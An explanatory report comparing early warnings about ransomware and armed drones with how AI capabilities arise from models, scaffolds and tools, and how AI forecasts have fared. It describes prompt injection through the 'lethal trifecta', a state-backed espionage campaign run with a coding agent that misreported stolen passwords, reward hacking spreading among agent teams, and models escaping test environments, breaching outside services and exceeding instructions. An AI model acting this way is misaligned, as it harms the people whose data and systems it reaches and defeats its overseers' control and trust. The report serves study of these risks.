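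Ransom payments also understate the harm. One attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $2.5 billion of economic damage, about three times what victims worldwide paid in 2025. WannaCry spread by itself in May 2017 and locked more than 200,000 computers in over 150 countries.

The number of attacks is still growing, although fewer victims pay. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that gangs named a record 2,830 victims on their websites in the third quarter of 2026. Chainalysis estimates that 28 per cent of victims paid in 2025. Criminals can also buy the parts separately. The average price of access to a company's network fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, and Chainalysis warns that AI is helping to industrialize that trade.

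Some gangs no longer encrypt their victims' data, the part of the attack that Young and Yung invented. *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), from Coveware, a firm that helps victims respond, describes gangs that only steal data and threaten to publish it. Backups don't protect against this. But a victim whose computers still work has less reason to pay, and nearly 80 per cent of the firm's cases in the third quarter ended without a payment. Coveware expects some gangs to return to simpler ways of disrupting their victims.

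### Warnings about drones

A small armed drone combines electric motors, a light battery, motion sensors, satellite positioning, a camera and a radio link with an explosive. Smartphone production made several of these parts small and cheap, and shops were selling ready-to-fly camera drones by about 2013.

The warnings began earlier. RAND's *Future Air and Missile Threats* (2002) compared six possible future worlds and warned the US Army that global trade would make cruise missiles and armed drones cheaper and easier to get. American soldiers had rarely had to worry about air attack since early in the Second World War. Miasnikov's *Threat of Terrorism Using Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (June 2004) observed that earlier studies had concentrated on hostile states and on converted missiles or small aeroplanes, and examined terrorists instead.

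Five months later the Lebanese group Hezbollah flew a drone over northern Israel for nearly half an hour, according to *Terrorists Develop Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, 2004). *Remotely Piloted Innovation* (Rassler, 2016) reproduces a photograph of a drone that Pakistani forces found in a 2005 raid on a suspected al-Qaeda hideout.

*Terrorists' Unmanned Air Force* (2006) contrasted drones with ballistic missiles, which are expensive and hard to develop in secret. Drones were small and cheap, and "you could buy one tomorrow". The article noted that a model aircraft with a six-foot wingspan had crossed the Atlantic in 2003, and described a scenario in which terrorists launch a mass drone attack from a ship in international waters.

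Ten years passed before any armed group used such machines in large numbers. In October 2016 an Islamic State drone exploded and killed two Kurdish fighters who had picked it up in northern Iraq. Over the following months the group dropped small explosives on Iraqi troops around Mosul. General Raymond Thomas, who led US special operations forces, said in May 2017 that 70 drones had flown there within 24 hours and that the Iraqi advance had almost stopped.

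The war in Ukraine involved far more drones. Ukraine's defence ministry said in March 2025 that it had bought more than 1.5 million drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. The 2025 plan averages roughly 12,000 a day, compared with 70 on a day that an American general singled out as exceptional.

These warnings were right about the parts and mostly right that people would arm hobby drones, but less reliable on who would do it and where. The 2006 scenario had terrorists attacking a city from long range, whereas the Islamic State flew drones short distances over a battlefield, and by far the largest users have been the armies of two states. Chávez and Swed explain in *Off The Shelf* why the same product attracted both kinds of user. Air power used to be scarce because it was costly and complicated, and a commercial drone gives some of it to states and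 armed groups that could never afford an air force.

### What the warnings changed

There is little evidence that Young and Yung's warning changed anything before the attacks came. They complained in 2017 that security companies had been reluctant even to discuss the attack in detail. Governments acted after the damage was done. California passed a law against ransomware after a Hollywood hospital paid $17,000 in Bitcoin, and the US health department decided that locking up patients' records counts as a data breach even if nobody steals them.

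The drone warnings mostly led to more studies. According to Gormley's *Addressing the Spread of Cruise Missiles and Unmanned Air Vehicles (UAVs)*, the US Congress asked its audit office in September 2003 to investigate how well existing measures dealt with the spread of cruise missiles and drones. In *The Threat of the Use of Small UAVs by Terrorists* (2011), Miasnikov was still presenting findings he had published seven years earlier. Some manufacturers later programmed their drones to stay out of restricted areas, and armed groups began to find ways around the limits.

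| Threat | Early warning | Use on a large scale | Years between | What defenders needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 1996 | From 2013 | 17 | Backups and prompt updates, perhaps a year's work for one organization |
| Drones flown by armed groups | 2004 | 2016 | 12 | New sensors and weapons, about ten years at the usual pace of military buying |
| Drones flown by armies | 2002 | From 2022 | 20 | The same |

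On these rough estimates, every warning came early enough. The ransomware warning was early by more than a decade, but defenders also missed much easier deadlines. About two months before the WannaCry attack, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that the attack exploited, but thousands of organizations had not installed it.

Drones were a harder case. In 2002 RAND told the US Army to start work on defences at once, because weapons take so long to develop and buy. Had the army followed this advice, it would have had new defences by about 2012, in time for Mosul. But it would probably have designed them against the threats it knew, which were cruise missiles and drones the size of aeroplanes. Engineers need to know how large, fast and cheap the target will be, and the general warning did not include that. Once soldiers in Ukraine could see the drones they faced, they improvised jammers and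 nets within months, though drone makers soon found ways around both.

Waiting can also be the right decision. In 2008 RAND studied drone and cruise missile attacks launched on the United States from near its borders. SpaceNews reported that RAND concluded interceptors and sensors would cost too much for the size of the threat, and that policing and controls on the spread of weapons were a better use of money. RAND also judged that attackers had other methods that were as good or better. This advice was the opposite of the 2002 warning, but the two concerned different targets, and both look reasonable. Attackers did use drones against soldiers abroad, and nobody launched the feared raid on an American city in the years after 2008.

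### A predicted harm that has not arrived

Ransomware and armed drones both came about, but another harmful combination that experts predicted just as seriously has not happened at scale. Security specialists have discussed the possibility of terrorists using drones to kill large numbers of people with chemical, biological or radioactive material since at least the early 2000s, and cheap drones have been widely available for more than ten years.

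The most similar events so far have been much smaller. In 2015 a Japanese protester landed a drone carrying slightly radioactive sand on the roof of the prime minister's office, and nobody was hurt. Ukraine says Russian troops have dropped gas grenades from drones thousands of times, but that is an army using irritants on soldiers in trenches.

The dangerous material, rather than the drone, was always the limiting part of this combination. The material is hard to obtain and governments guard it. A cheap drone carries little and does not fly for long, and a terrorist who had the material would have other ways of using it. Forecasters who watched the price of drones fall were tracking a part that was already cheap enough.

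If the chance of an attack had been 10 per cent a year since 2004, the chance of seeing none by 2026 would be only about one in ten. At 3 per cent a year, it would be about even. The lack of an attack is therefore evidence against the view that one was likely in any given year, but it barely weakens the case that the risk was small but serious. Policing may also have prevented an attack.

Gormley, in *Unmanned Air Vehicles as Terror Weapons*, drew the opposite lesson from the attacks of 11 September 2001, that planners must not confuse unfamiliar threats with improbable ones. Before the attacks, the people protecting the Pentagon had worried about familiar airborne threats, not hijacked airliners. His rule guards against missing a threat, but many unfamiliar threats really are improbable, and the rule doesn't help a defence ministry choose which ones to prepare for.

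### Score on the four tests

| Test | Ransomware | Armed small drones |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Partly passed. Malicious software and encryption were ready in 1996, but nobody could date the arrival of a payment channel that criminals could use. | Passed. By 2006 writers knew that small, cheap aircraft with cameras and satellite positioning were on sale. |
| Product | Passed. Young and Yung described it in 1996, with only a rough idea of how victims would pay. | Passed. Miasnikov examined terrorist use in 2004, although the best-known scenarios involved long-range attacks on cities. |
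| Date | Not attempted. The attack came 17 years after the paper. | Not attempted. Writers treated the threat as current more than ten years before large-scale use. |
| Effects | Partly passed. Young and Yung foresaw extortion and the value of backups, but gave no idea of an industry that would collect about $1 billion a year. | Partly passed. RAND foresaw that American troops could no longer count on safe skies, but none of these warnings described armies using drones by the million. |

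## How AI capabilities arise from models, tools and infrastructure

Someone who wants an AI system to do something new can often add the missing part in minutes by installing software or changing a setting, whereas an extortionist in 1996 had to wait more than a decade for a payment method that police could not easily trace. The people who add these parts to AI systems usually don't work for the company that trained the model, which may never have tested the combination they create.

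### The parts of an AI system

The central part is the trained model. A language model by itself can only take in text, and often images, and produce more text. To do anything else it needs a *scaffold*, the software around the model that gives it memory, tools, repeated attempts and a way to act. Many researchers use the word "harness" for the same thing. A scaffold for writing software usually works in a loop:

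1. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, a list of tools, the task and a history of the work so far.
2. The model replies with text that asks for a tool, for example to open a file or run a command.
3. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the history.
4. The loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or length.

An AI system that works like this is an *agent*. Scaffolds for agents can be very simple. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested one whose only tool runs commands and which could not shorten the history when it grew too long for the model to read. Products such as Anthropic's Claude Code add tools for searching and editing files, and shorten the history automatically.

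| Part | What it adds | What can change after a test of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Knowledge and reasoning | Nothing, unless someone trains it further or replaces it |
| Scaffold | Instructions, memory and the loop | The developers of popular coding scaffolds release more than two updates a day |
| Tools | Web search, running code, e-mail, laboratory equipment | Users and companies can add tools at any time |
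| Computing power while running | Longer work and more attempts | Whoever pays can increase it for any task |
| Permissions and networks | The accounts, files and computers that the system can reach | Each user or administrator sets them, sometimes by mistake |

A test therefore covers one version of a system, and the parts around the model keep changing. At two updates a day, a scaffold goes through about 180 versions in three months. Most of these updates matter little. Liu and Han cite a study in which 35 successive releases of one scaffold brought no significant gain for a fixed model, although they nearly doubled the amount of text the model processed.

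### How small errors add up

Suppose that a task has 50 steps, that an agent must get every step right, and that it gets each one right with probability p. If errors at different steps are independent, then

chance of completing the task = p^50

An agent that is 95 per cent reliable at each step completes a 50-step task about 8 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent reliability, it succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. A gain of four percentage points at each step therefore makes the whole task nearly eight times as likely to succeed.

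A tool can have an even larger effect. Suppose a checking tool catches every error and lets the agent try the step once more. A step fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.25 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.05) for the agent that gets 95 per cent of steps right on the first attempt. Its chance of completing the task rises from 8 to 88 per cent, with the same model and only about 5 per cent more attempts.

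| Reliability per step | No retry | One retry, perfect checker | One retry, checker misses half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 60.5% | 5.9% |
| 95% | 7.7% | 88.2% | 26.4% |
| 97% | 21.8% | 95.6% | 45.9% |
| 99% | 60.5% | 99.5% | 77.6% |

The same arithmetic turns steady progress in a part into a fairly abrupt change in the whole. If the error rate per step starts at 10 per cent and halves every year, the chance of completing the task without a checker is 0.5 per cent at the start, then 8, 28, 53 and 73 per cent in the next four years. Someone who needs the agent to succeed at least half the time will not find it useful until three years after the start. A forecaster could calculate that date from the trend in reliability and the number of steps, but people rarely know either. This is one reason researchers instead measure the length of the tasks that agents can complete.

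These figures depend on steps being independent, but real steps are not, because some tasks are harder than others from beginning to end. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test of agents on software problems, the choice of task explained 32 per cent of the variation in success and the choice of model only 2.7 per cent. Suppose an agent is 99.9 per cent reliable at each step of half its tasks and 90.1 per cent reliable at each step of the rest. It averages 95 per cent per step, but it completes about 48 per cent of the tasks instead of 8 per cent.

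A second attempt is also likely to fail where the first one did. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents on chains of software requests. In 139 of the 264 cases where a model failed the same chain under two different scaffolds, its first error came at the same request both times. Some of these matches would occur by chance, but the rate suggests that many errors come from limits in the model's ability rather than bad luck. If a retry fixes only half of the errors that a perfect checker catches, the 95 per cent agent completes the task 28 per cent of the time instead of 88 per cent.

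Perfect checkers are also rare. Checking is easiest where a computer shows at once whether something worked, as when a program runs or crashes, and much harder for a legal argument or a biology experiment. The gains from retries should therefore be larger in software, including hacking, than in most physical work.

The formula is too pessimistic in one way, because an agent can notice and repair an early mistake. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that, on the harder tasks, scaffolds with a separate planning stage recovered from errors more often than a simple loop did.

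### Gains without retraining

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques for improving a model after its main training. They divided the techniques into five types: tools, better prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for a short extra round of training. To compare them, they expressed each gain as the increase in training computing power that would produce the same improvement. For example, if a model with a search engine does as well as a similar model trained with five times as much computing power, the gain from the search engine is 5.

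| Technique | Gain, as a multiple of training compute | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 | 0.1% | The same |
| A web browser for answering questions | Over 13 | 0.01% | The same |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 | None | 10 times |
| An agent that gives sub-tasks to copies of the model | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |
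| A checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. The extra training typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. They cite an estimate of $50 million for the computing power used to train GPT-4, so 1 per cent would be $500,000, and the cheapest techniques, at under 0.01 per cent, would cost less than $5,000. Many more people can afford these sums than can afford to train a leading model. Some of the gains also require spending more each time the model runs, as the table shows.

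Davidson and colleagues took their numbers from other papers, without running experiments, and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains are also narrow. A calculator helps a model with arithmetic, while more training usually helps with almost everything. The estimates describe older models, and developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools, so some of what had to be added to a model in 2023 is now built in.

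The choice of scaffold seems to matter less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved 23.2 per cent of a set of software problems under one scaffold and 38.8 per cent under another. Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2 and 77.6 per cent under three scaffolds, and part of that range comes from the difference between the two versions of the model.

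Starace predicted the same pattern in advance and did not find it. He tested five models, each under three scaffolds, on questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants that requires browsing the web and reading files. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed the score of Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model he tested, by 28 percentage points, more than for Anthropic's two smaller models. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the gap was 6 points. The 28-point figure excludes runs spoiled by a software defect, and it falls to 14 if those runs count as wrong answers. The simplest scaffold also had a different set of tools, so Starace could not fully separate the effect of the loop from that of the tools.

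Liu and Han tested whether changing the scaffold affects results more than rerunning the same system does. They ran seven models under three scaffolds on real software problems, then repeated many of the runs unchanged. Changing the scaffold altered the result on about 13 per cent of the hardest problems, and rerunning the same system altered about as many. Most of the differences between scaffolds that they could measure precisely were within 5 points, and no scaffold was best for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of the 45 hardest problems under each scaffold.

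Some pairings of model and scaffold were exceptions. With one model, the free scaffold OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other scaffolds. That model's answers had hit a length limit, and OpenCode did not prompt it to continue. With another model, OpenCode scored 14 points above one of the other scaffolds. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* found that no scaffold raised any model's success rate above its rate with the simplest scaffold, and that one scaffold cut a model's rate by 29 points. More tools do not always help either. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a case in which reducing an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80 to 100 per cent.

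*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the code of eleven agents, offers an explanation that would reconcile most of these findings. Below a minimum, with no loop, tools or memory, an agent cannot work at all. Adding a few basic parts quickly raises its success rate, and further work on the scaffold mostly improves safety and convenience. The evidence is only suggestive, but a minimal scaffold with a leading model solves about 74 per cent of a standard set of software problems. Liu and Han compared finished products that were all well past the minimum, so they would naturally find small differences. Connecting a model to any working scaffold produces the large gain, and anyone can do that with free software.

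A poor connection between a model and a test can also hide what the model can do. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same model and scaffold scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal adapter connecting them to the test and 73.4 per cent with a complete one. A safety tester using the minimal adapter would have recorded about a quarter of the score that a user with the complete one would have reached. Getting a model's best performance in a test, including by giving it good tools, is called *elicitation*.

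Scaffolds with similar scores can differ greatly in cost. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) compared three scaffolds using the same model. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 points, but one scaffold used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. Tokens are the short pieces of text that AI companies charge for. Lower costs matter for combinations because an attack that is too expensive to try on a thousand targets may become affordable when someone writes a more economical scaffold. Spending more doesn't guarantee success. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, failed attempts typically produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as successful ones.

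Scaffolds can also affect how well a model follows rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether models followed rules of conduct for banks in 156 cases. One model handled 93.6 per cent correctly when the scaffold included a reviewing step, but 82.1 per cent when the model could find the bank's policy only by searching. The scaffold made no measurable difference for another model, but the first model's results show that a developer cannot assume a safe result under one scaffold will hold under another.

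### An espionage campaign with an ordinary coding agent

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

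The group mostly relied on existing parts. Claude Code was a commercial product for programmers, and the hacking tools the group connected to it were largely standard ones that security testers use. Combining them added speed and coordination, because one system could inspect a network, choose the next action and record the results with little supervision. If people did only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations.

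Anthropic also wrote that the model's output sometimes listed passwords as obtained when they did not work. Such errors can stop a long task when nobody checks each step. The group kept people involved at the most important points. Anthropic is the only source for most of these details, and some security researchers criticized its report for including too little technical evidence for outsiders to check. The estimate of 80 to 90 per cent is therefore less certain than the finding that a state-backed group used a commercial agent in real attacks.

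*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that people can misuse several models together even when each is safe on its own, so tests of one model at a time can miss this risk.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way to send messages

An assistant that manages someone's e-mail can read private messages, receive text from strangers and send messages. Each ability is useful and fairly harmless alone. But language models sometimes treat text in an e-mail or on a web page as instructions from their user, so a stranger who hides an instruction in an e-mail may get the assistant to send back private data. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination of abilities the "lethal trifecta" in 2025.

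The three abilities can each be on or off, which gives eight possible set-ups, and this theft works only when all three are on. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without untrusted text the stranger cannot reach the assistant, and without a way to send messages the assistant cannot send the data out. Testing every pair of abilities would therefore reveal no problem. Programs that use patents to predict which pairs of technologies will be combined have the same weakness with inventions that need three.

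Users often add the last ability after any testing is done, by connecting one more account or installing one more tool. Removing one of the three prevents the theft but makes the assistant much less useful. Untrusted text is especially hard to remove because it includes almost every web page and incoming message.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams, so one agent's behaviour can depend on what the others have done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade code written only to pass that test, and an honest agent could submit correct code or report the fault.

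When agents running on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of what each teammate had submitted. The record labelled code that passed the tests as accepted. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Even in the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given it. A developer could add such a sentence to a scaffold without expecting it to affect honesty.

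Even at the lower rate of 7 per cent, a team of 16 agents acting independently would have about a 69 per cent chance of including at least one that cheats. In a later experiment with the same model, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent. Testing only single agents would therefore have made the problem look minor.

Vaid expected agents to copy a cheat mainly because a label marking it as accepted gave them permission. The label did matter, since adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. They had also seen code in the record that passed a test honest code could not pass, so they may have been copying a method that worked.

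Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially early. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see six neighbours' work and no work was labelled "accepted", cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 per cent when they posted warnings. Once a cheat had been recorded as accepted, 82 per cent of agents still cheated despite a warning.

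The effect varied between models. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for another OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites other work in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so these results are not a general ranking.

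The experiments covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem. The experiments are strong evidence that a shared record can change what agents do, but they do not show how often a first cheat appears in the agent teams that companies run.

### A model reaches the internet

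In Liu and Han's early runs, agents could use the web, and in 71 per cent of trials with two families of models they downloaded the published solution to the problem. Network access had turned a test of programming into a test of searching, although the model and the task were the same. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the connection.

OpenAI had two much more serious incidents in 2026. In July its models left a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then introduced new rules meant to keep control of its models during training.

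On 20 September an agent in a training run found another way out of its restricted environment. It was meant to practise search tasks using only a stored copy of the web, but it used a gap in the network filter to reach a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Its safety case, the written argument that the work was safe enough, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

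That assumption was about the network, so further tests of the model's knowledge or intentions could not have confirmed it. The agent's permissions also differed from those OpenAI believed it had granted. In the table of parts, this difference is a change that nobody decided to make, and a forecaster who relied on the documented set-up would have missed it.

OpenAI announced the wider pause just after disclosing other incidents from the summer, in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. One agent posted freely available information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the incidents did not appear to expose private information, but OpenAI was concerned enough to warn the agencies.

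OpenAI had resumed training by 24 October after overhauling its security, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The same model has different tools, permissions and users at each stage.

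## How forecasts of AI capabilities have fared

Most published forecasts concern an AI model's scores on tests, because the tools and permissions around the model change too often for anyone to track them all. These component forecasts estimate how good a model will be at programming or virology, but not what people could do with a model that good.

### How long a task a model can complete

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit organization that tests AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person needs for the task. The model itself usually takes much less time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

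1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to work on self-contained tasks, and records how long the successful attempts take.
2. Its staff connect a model to a scaffold and try it on a small set of tasks, so that they can choose a suitable scaffold and fix failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability.
3. The model attempts each task in a larger set six times. Reviewers look for successes that it got by cheating and correct the scores.
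4. The staff fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people need.

The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has an 80 per cent chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 20 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour one. These are averages over many tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks of roughly that length it always completed a third, always failed a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

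*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025. The best model then, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The table also includes two estimates from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025).

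| Period | Time to double | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

A forecaster in March 2025 who started from 50 minutes and assumed a doubling every seven months would have predicted about six hours for November 2026. The real figure was 27 hours, more than four times as long, and that forecast would not have reached it until early 2028. But Kwa and colleagues had also noted that the doubling time might have fallen to about four months in 2024. At that rate, 50 minutes grows to almost exactly 27 hours over the same 20 months. A forecaster could therefore have made the better prediction, though it relied on about a year of data against several years of slower growth.

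*AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* reports that even Cotra, a specialist at METR, revised her early 2026 predictions after a month because she had underestimated how fast software agents would improve. The agents' longest time horizon had risen from about 5 to about 12 hours in ten weeks.

The doubling time is more trustworthy than any single time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need to complete the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which is a little over four months of progress at the current pace. METR also warns that its older set of tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.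 It has since added longer tasks, so the 50-minute and 27-hour horizons come from different sets.

Doubling a model's time horizon does not always take the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If models had improved at a constant rate, their horizons should have grown more slowly after passing 30 minutes. They grew faster, so the models were probably improving even more quickly than the doubling times suggest.

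### A combined index

Forecasting scores on a single test is a problem in practice because models soon reach the top. In its yearly AI report, the university institute Stanford HAI (2026) finds that tests meant to be challenging for years stop being so within months. The leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI.

The research group Epoch AI gets around this by putting many tests on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that

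score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100 per cent, so a model scores 50 per cent when C equals D. Most tests share some models with other tests, so a computer can estimate every C and D together. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests.

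The published version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On 9 December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put progress at 15.5 points a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 13 to 18. The best score at the time was 153, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The table extends that trend and compares it with the scores Epoch AI had published by August 2026. It also includes an older, slower trend.

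| Trend | Forecast for | Predicted best score | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year, from June 2024 | August 2025 | 137 | 150 |
| 15.5 points a year, from November 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 161.7 (160.3 to 163.1) | 162.5 |
| 15.5 points a year, from November 2025 | 1 August 2026 | 163.9 (162.2 to 165.7) | 162.5 |

The December 2025 trend was less than one point too low in June, a gap equal to under three weeks of progress. By August it was more than a point too high, because no public model had yet scored higher than Claude Fable 5.

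The 2024 trend did much worse. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that these improved by 14 points a year, while other models improved by 6. Ho and colleagues tested a forecast from the same month with their own version of the index and found only a slight underestimate, so the size of the miss depends on how the forecaster fits the trend line.

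Ho and colleagues also converted the index into time horizons. On their scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, the best models gain about 0.55 a year, and

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

For late November 2026 this gives about 41 hours, with a range of 26 to 73 hours because the yearly gain is uncertain. Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours, at the low end of that range. A forecaster could therefore have predicted both measures quite well by late 2025, when the effect of reasoning models was already visible.

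Trends in public models are a weaker guide to what companies have not released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's internal data. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the finding that capabilities there had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year before, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times and notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Outsiders cannot check much of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The speed-up is also a combined capability, because it depends on the company's computing power and staff as well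 as its models.

Expert panels have revised their forecasts by far larger amounts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The date for full automation of work moved from 2164 to 2116. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, and Sarma and colleagues say the field "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration".

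### Forecasts that came too early

In August 2025 Greenblatt looked back at arguments for very fast AI progress that year, which he had found reasonably compelling. They might have implied a time horizon of eight hours by then, but GPT-5, released that month, reached only a little over two hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, according to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. AI therefore passed eight hours at most six months later than the arguments might have implied.

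Forecasts of what AI would do in ordinary work have overshot by much more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared predicted horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on research tasks that their staff had given to AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizons people estimate from Epoch AI's index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI soon automates AI research, were more than 110 times as long as either.

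For the best model available on 1 September 2026, Naam compares a converted estimate of 26.7 hours with OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes, a ratio of 133. Part of this gap comes from an error in the conversion. In the past, a model's horizon at 80 per cent success has been about a quarter of its horizon at 50 per cent, so METR's 27 hours would mean roughly 7 hours at 80 per cent, and the converted estimate was about four times too high. The remaining gap, a factor of more than 30, is between results on METR's tasks and on OpenAI's.

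METR had said its tasks were "cleaner" than real work, with clear instructions and automatic checking. Company staff also make vague requests, and some of their tasks may be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. Naam's comparison is strong evidence against treating a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of a researcher's job. It is weaker evidence about the trend, because the company data cover only a few months.

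METR has begun to test less well-defined tasks itself. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Breaking into software

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company did not release it to the public. It gave selected organizations access first, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix security flaws in their software.

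A hacker must find a flaw in a program and then write an *exploit*, code that uses the flaw to make the program do something it should not. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on both abilities.

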